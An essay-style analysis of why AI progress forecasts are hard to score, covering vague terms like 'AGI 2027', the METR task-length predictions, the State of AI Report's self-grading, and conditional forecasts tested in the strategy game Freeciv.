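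Anthropic's official forecast is hard to score. In March 2025 the company told the American government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The forecast is now coming due. AI has outdone almost every mathematician, but the company did not say how to compare an AI with a Nobel-winning biologist or how many disciplines count as "most". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to supply a more testable version of the forecast before giving reasons for scepticism.

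People who grade their own forecasts can reach very different conclusions about the same period. Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct, including that AI agents would not become reliable. He and Todd may both have scored themselves fairly, since Todd's clearest misses concerned test scores, while several of Marcus's successes concerned things AI still could not do. But "reliable" has no threshold, so that grade depends heavily on who gives it. Marcus also has a public bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage about a list of tasks. He wrote that no system had solved more than four of them, "or maybe any", so even a list of separate tasks apparently left room for doubt.

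Forecasters underestimated AI progress on some measures and in some periods, but not all. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that they overestimated progress on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, where they expected scores near 90% and the actual scores were closer to 80%. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress overall than occurred, according to the AI Futures Project's own scoring. A July 2021 analysis of 64 settled AI questions, described on Open Philanthropy's website, found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters had overestimated progress.

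Todd's comparison also separates capability from impact. Forecasters underestimated AI's test performance and revenue, but most correctly predicted that it would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. A reader told only that "almost everyone underestimated AI" might assume that forecasters underestimated job losses too.

Some forecasts can be shown to be overconfident before they come due. Nicholas Carlini asked readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030 and had them give ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. If they judged their uncertainty well, about nine in ten ranges would contain it. On a question about how AI would rank in a programming contest, Carlini (2025) found that no possible answer fell within more than half of the ranges. At least half of the respondents would therefore be wrong whatever happened, even though they could have given a range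 as wide as 0 to 100%.

### A task-length forecast overtaken by events

LEAP's eighth survey included a forecast that a single published number can settle. Panelists predicted the longest task length at which METR would have measured any AI succeeding 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours 6 minutes.

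The experts could still be right, because their median forecast of 3.4 hours was slightly longer than that. But the record can only rise, and it had made most of the predicted increase in under three weeks, with almost eight months to go. In October, Todd's own forecast of 6 hours by the end of the year still seemed on track, which would make the final figure nearly twice the experts' median.

The assumed rate of growth explains much of the difference. To get from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours at the end of December, task length has to double about every seven months. In April the AI Futures Project shortened its estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. At that rate, 1.5 hours becomes roughly 5.5 to 6.4 hours by the end of the year, close to Todd's forecast. A panelist could therefore have reached a different forecast from Todd's just by assuming a different doubling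 time, while sharing his general view of AI.

Even this question needs a rule about dates. Todd says AI reached 3 hours in April, presumably counting from the model's release, while the institute gives the date of METR's update in May. The difference doesn't matter for a December deadline, but it would have decided a bet on whether AI would reach 3 hours by the end of April.

### "AGI 2027"

The investor Nathan Benaich publishes an annual review of AI that ends with predictions for the next 12 months and grades the previous year's. He introduced the latest edition on 8 October in *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026). *AI predictions for 2027* (State of AI Report, 2026) lists nine new forecasts, the last of which reads, in full, "AGI 2027."

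The State of AI Report (2026) requires "a named event, a threshold, a deadline" in its grading rules and adds that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". The forecast "AGI 2027" gives a year but doesn't define AGI, so there is no way to tell whether the event has happened. The deadline is also unclear, because the other forecasts cover about a year from October 2026, whereas "2027" runs until December.

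The report's earlier predictions were usually more specific. It has graded 69 of them since 2018, with 33 hits, 23 misses and 13 "partials", which were right in direction but failed a condition. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if each partial counts as half a hit. The treatment of partials matters far more for the ten predictions from 2025, which had two hits, five partials and three misses. Their success rate is 20% if partials count as misses and 70% if they count as hits.

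One of those misses shows how a threshold makes a forecast easier to judge. The report predicted that AI agents would account for more than 5% of a major retailer's online sales and that spending on advertising through agents would reach $5 billion. Agents did start to buy things for people, but there was no evidence that they had reached either figure. If the report had predicted only that "AI shopping takes off", its writers could have called the prediction a success.

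The team grades its own predictions and warns readers to be suspicious of the partials, but some of the hits are doubtful too. In 2022 the team predicted that someone would train a leading language model on ten times as much data as an earlier model, Chinchilla. It graded this a hit because GPT-4 reportedly used about 13 trillion units of text, 9.3 times Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion. It also graded a 2021 prediction about image recognition as a hit, although the new system was slightly less accurate than the old one and about five times smaller instead of ten. By the report's own rules, both should have been partials. Readers can find such errors only because the report publishes each prediction's original wording and the reason for its grade.

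In the Korean commentary *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), Lee (2026) sorts the nine new predictions by how hard they will be to grade. Four should be easy to settle from public records, such as whether Visa or Mastercard introduces a rule on who pays when an AI agent's purchase goes wrong. Two can be graded only if companies admit to an incident, such as the theft of a leading model. Two more lack an agreed measure, such as the prediction that an autonomous AI team will beat human-led research. The ninth, "AGI 2027", is the only one Lee considers impossible to grade.

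Lee also offers a defence of leaving the term undefined. The prediction may be more of a declaration than a measurement, and because the choice of definition decides the answer, not choosing one could be more honest. But a writer who believes this can publish two definitions with a date for each. Without a definition, whoever grades the prediction in 2027 will have to choose one after seeing what AI can do.

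### What a precise question can miss

A question can be easy to settle even if the answer gives people little of the information they wanted. Metaculus once asked whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI. The answer was clearly no, but what a company says about its model depends on its lawyers and marketing as well as on the model itself.

Even a good measure can cause a similar problem. FrontierMath scores rose from 40% to 94% in about nine months, a correct sign that AI was becoming very strong at mathematics. But Todd had expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and having new ideas, and forecasting the score alone could not have shown whether that gap existed. Forecasters who care about discoveries need to ask about them directly, even though they are harder to define.

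People can also exploit precise wording. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) includes the complaint that people game the resolution criteria in prediction markets. Someone who notices that the wording differs from the obvious meaning can bet on the wording, and the price then no longer reflects the question as other readers understand it. Asking several questions on the same subject, each with a different measure, reduces this risk because one odd result matters less.

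### Conditional forecasts that nobody can score

A conditional forecast is often the most useful kind for a decision, but people can score it only if its condition comes true. In Karger and colleagues' survey, each person forecast economic growth after slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The panel's vote will select one of the three scenarios, so two thirds of those forecasts will never be scored. Economists and AI experts disagreed most about growth after rapid progress. The economists gave that scenario an average chance of 14%, so by their estimate there is an 86% chance that nobody will learn who was right about it.

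Forecasters have less incentive to be careful when a prediction depends on an unlikely event. If someone makes a dramatic prediction about what would follow an event with a 2% chance, it will almost certainly never be tested. Conditional questions can also take a long time to settle. In a Metaculus set about the world five years after AGI, the median forecast on one question is that 39.7% of working-age Americans will have a job, compared with roughly 60% now, though only 28 people had answered. If AGI arrives on the median date from the stricter AGI question, that forecast will be settled in late 2035. The forecast on another question is a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. Nobody would be alive to score a correct "yes", so a forecaster who cared only about their score should answer close to zero whatever they believed.

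Prediction markets have made little use of conditional questions, partly because they have to refund every bet when the condition fails. Alexander hopes that AI forecasters can help. The best of them now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, and they will answer conditional questions without a payout, so there are no bets to refund. But there still needs to be evidence that their answers are good. In tests by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still worse at such questions than the top superforecasters.

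An accurate conditional forecast may not tell policymakers what effect a law would have, because it also reflects the circumstances in which the law is likely to pass. Suppose someone asks whether there will be more serious AI accidents in 2029 if Congress passes a strict AI law in 2028. The right answer could be yes even if the law prevents accidents, because Congress is more likely to pass it after a series of accidents, and more may follow.

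Forecasters can reduce this problem by adding other relevant facts to the condition, such as how many accidents there were in 2027. But ten such facts, each true or false, produce 1,024 combinations. No human panel would work through them all, though an AI could. Checking the answers is harder, because nobody can observe both what happens if Congress passes the law and what happens if it doesn't.

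The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change a single decision and play on many times, then compare the results with and without the change. This lets them score ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts against known results. Alexander accepts that the real world is harder to predict than a game, but sees no obvious reason why the gaps between the three kinds of forecast should be much different there.

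According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it solved one in September.
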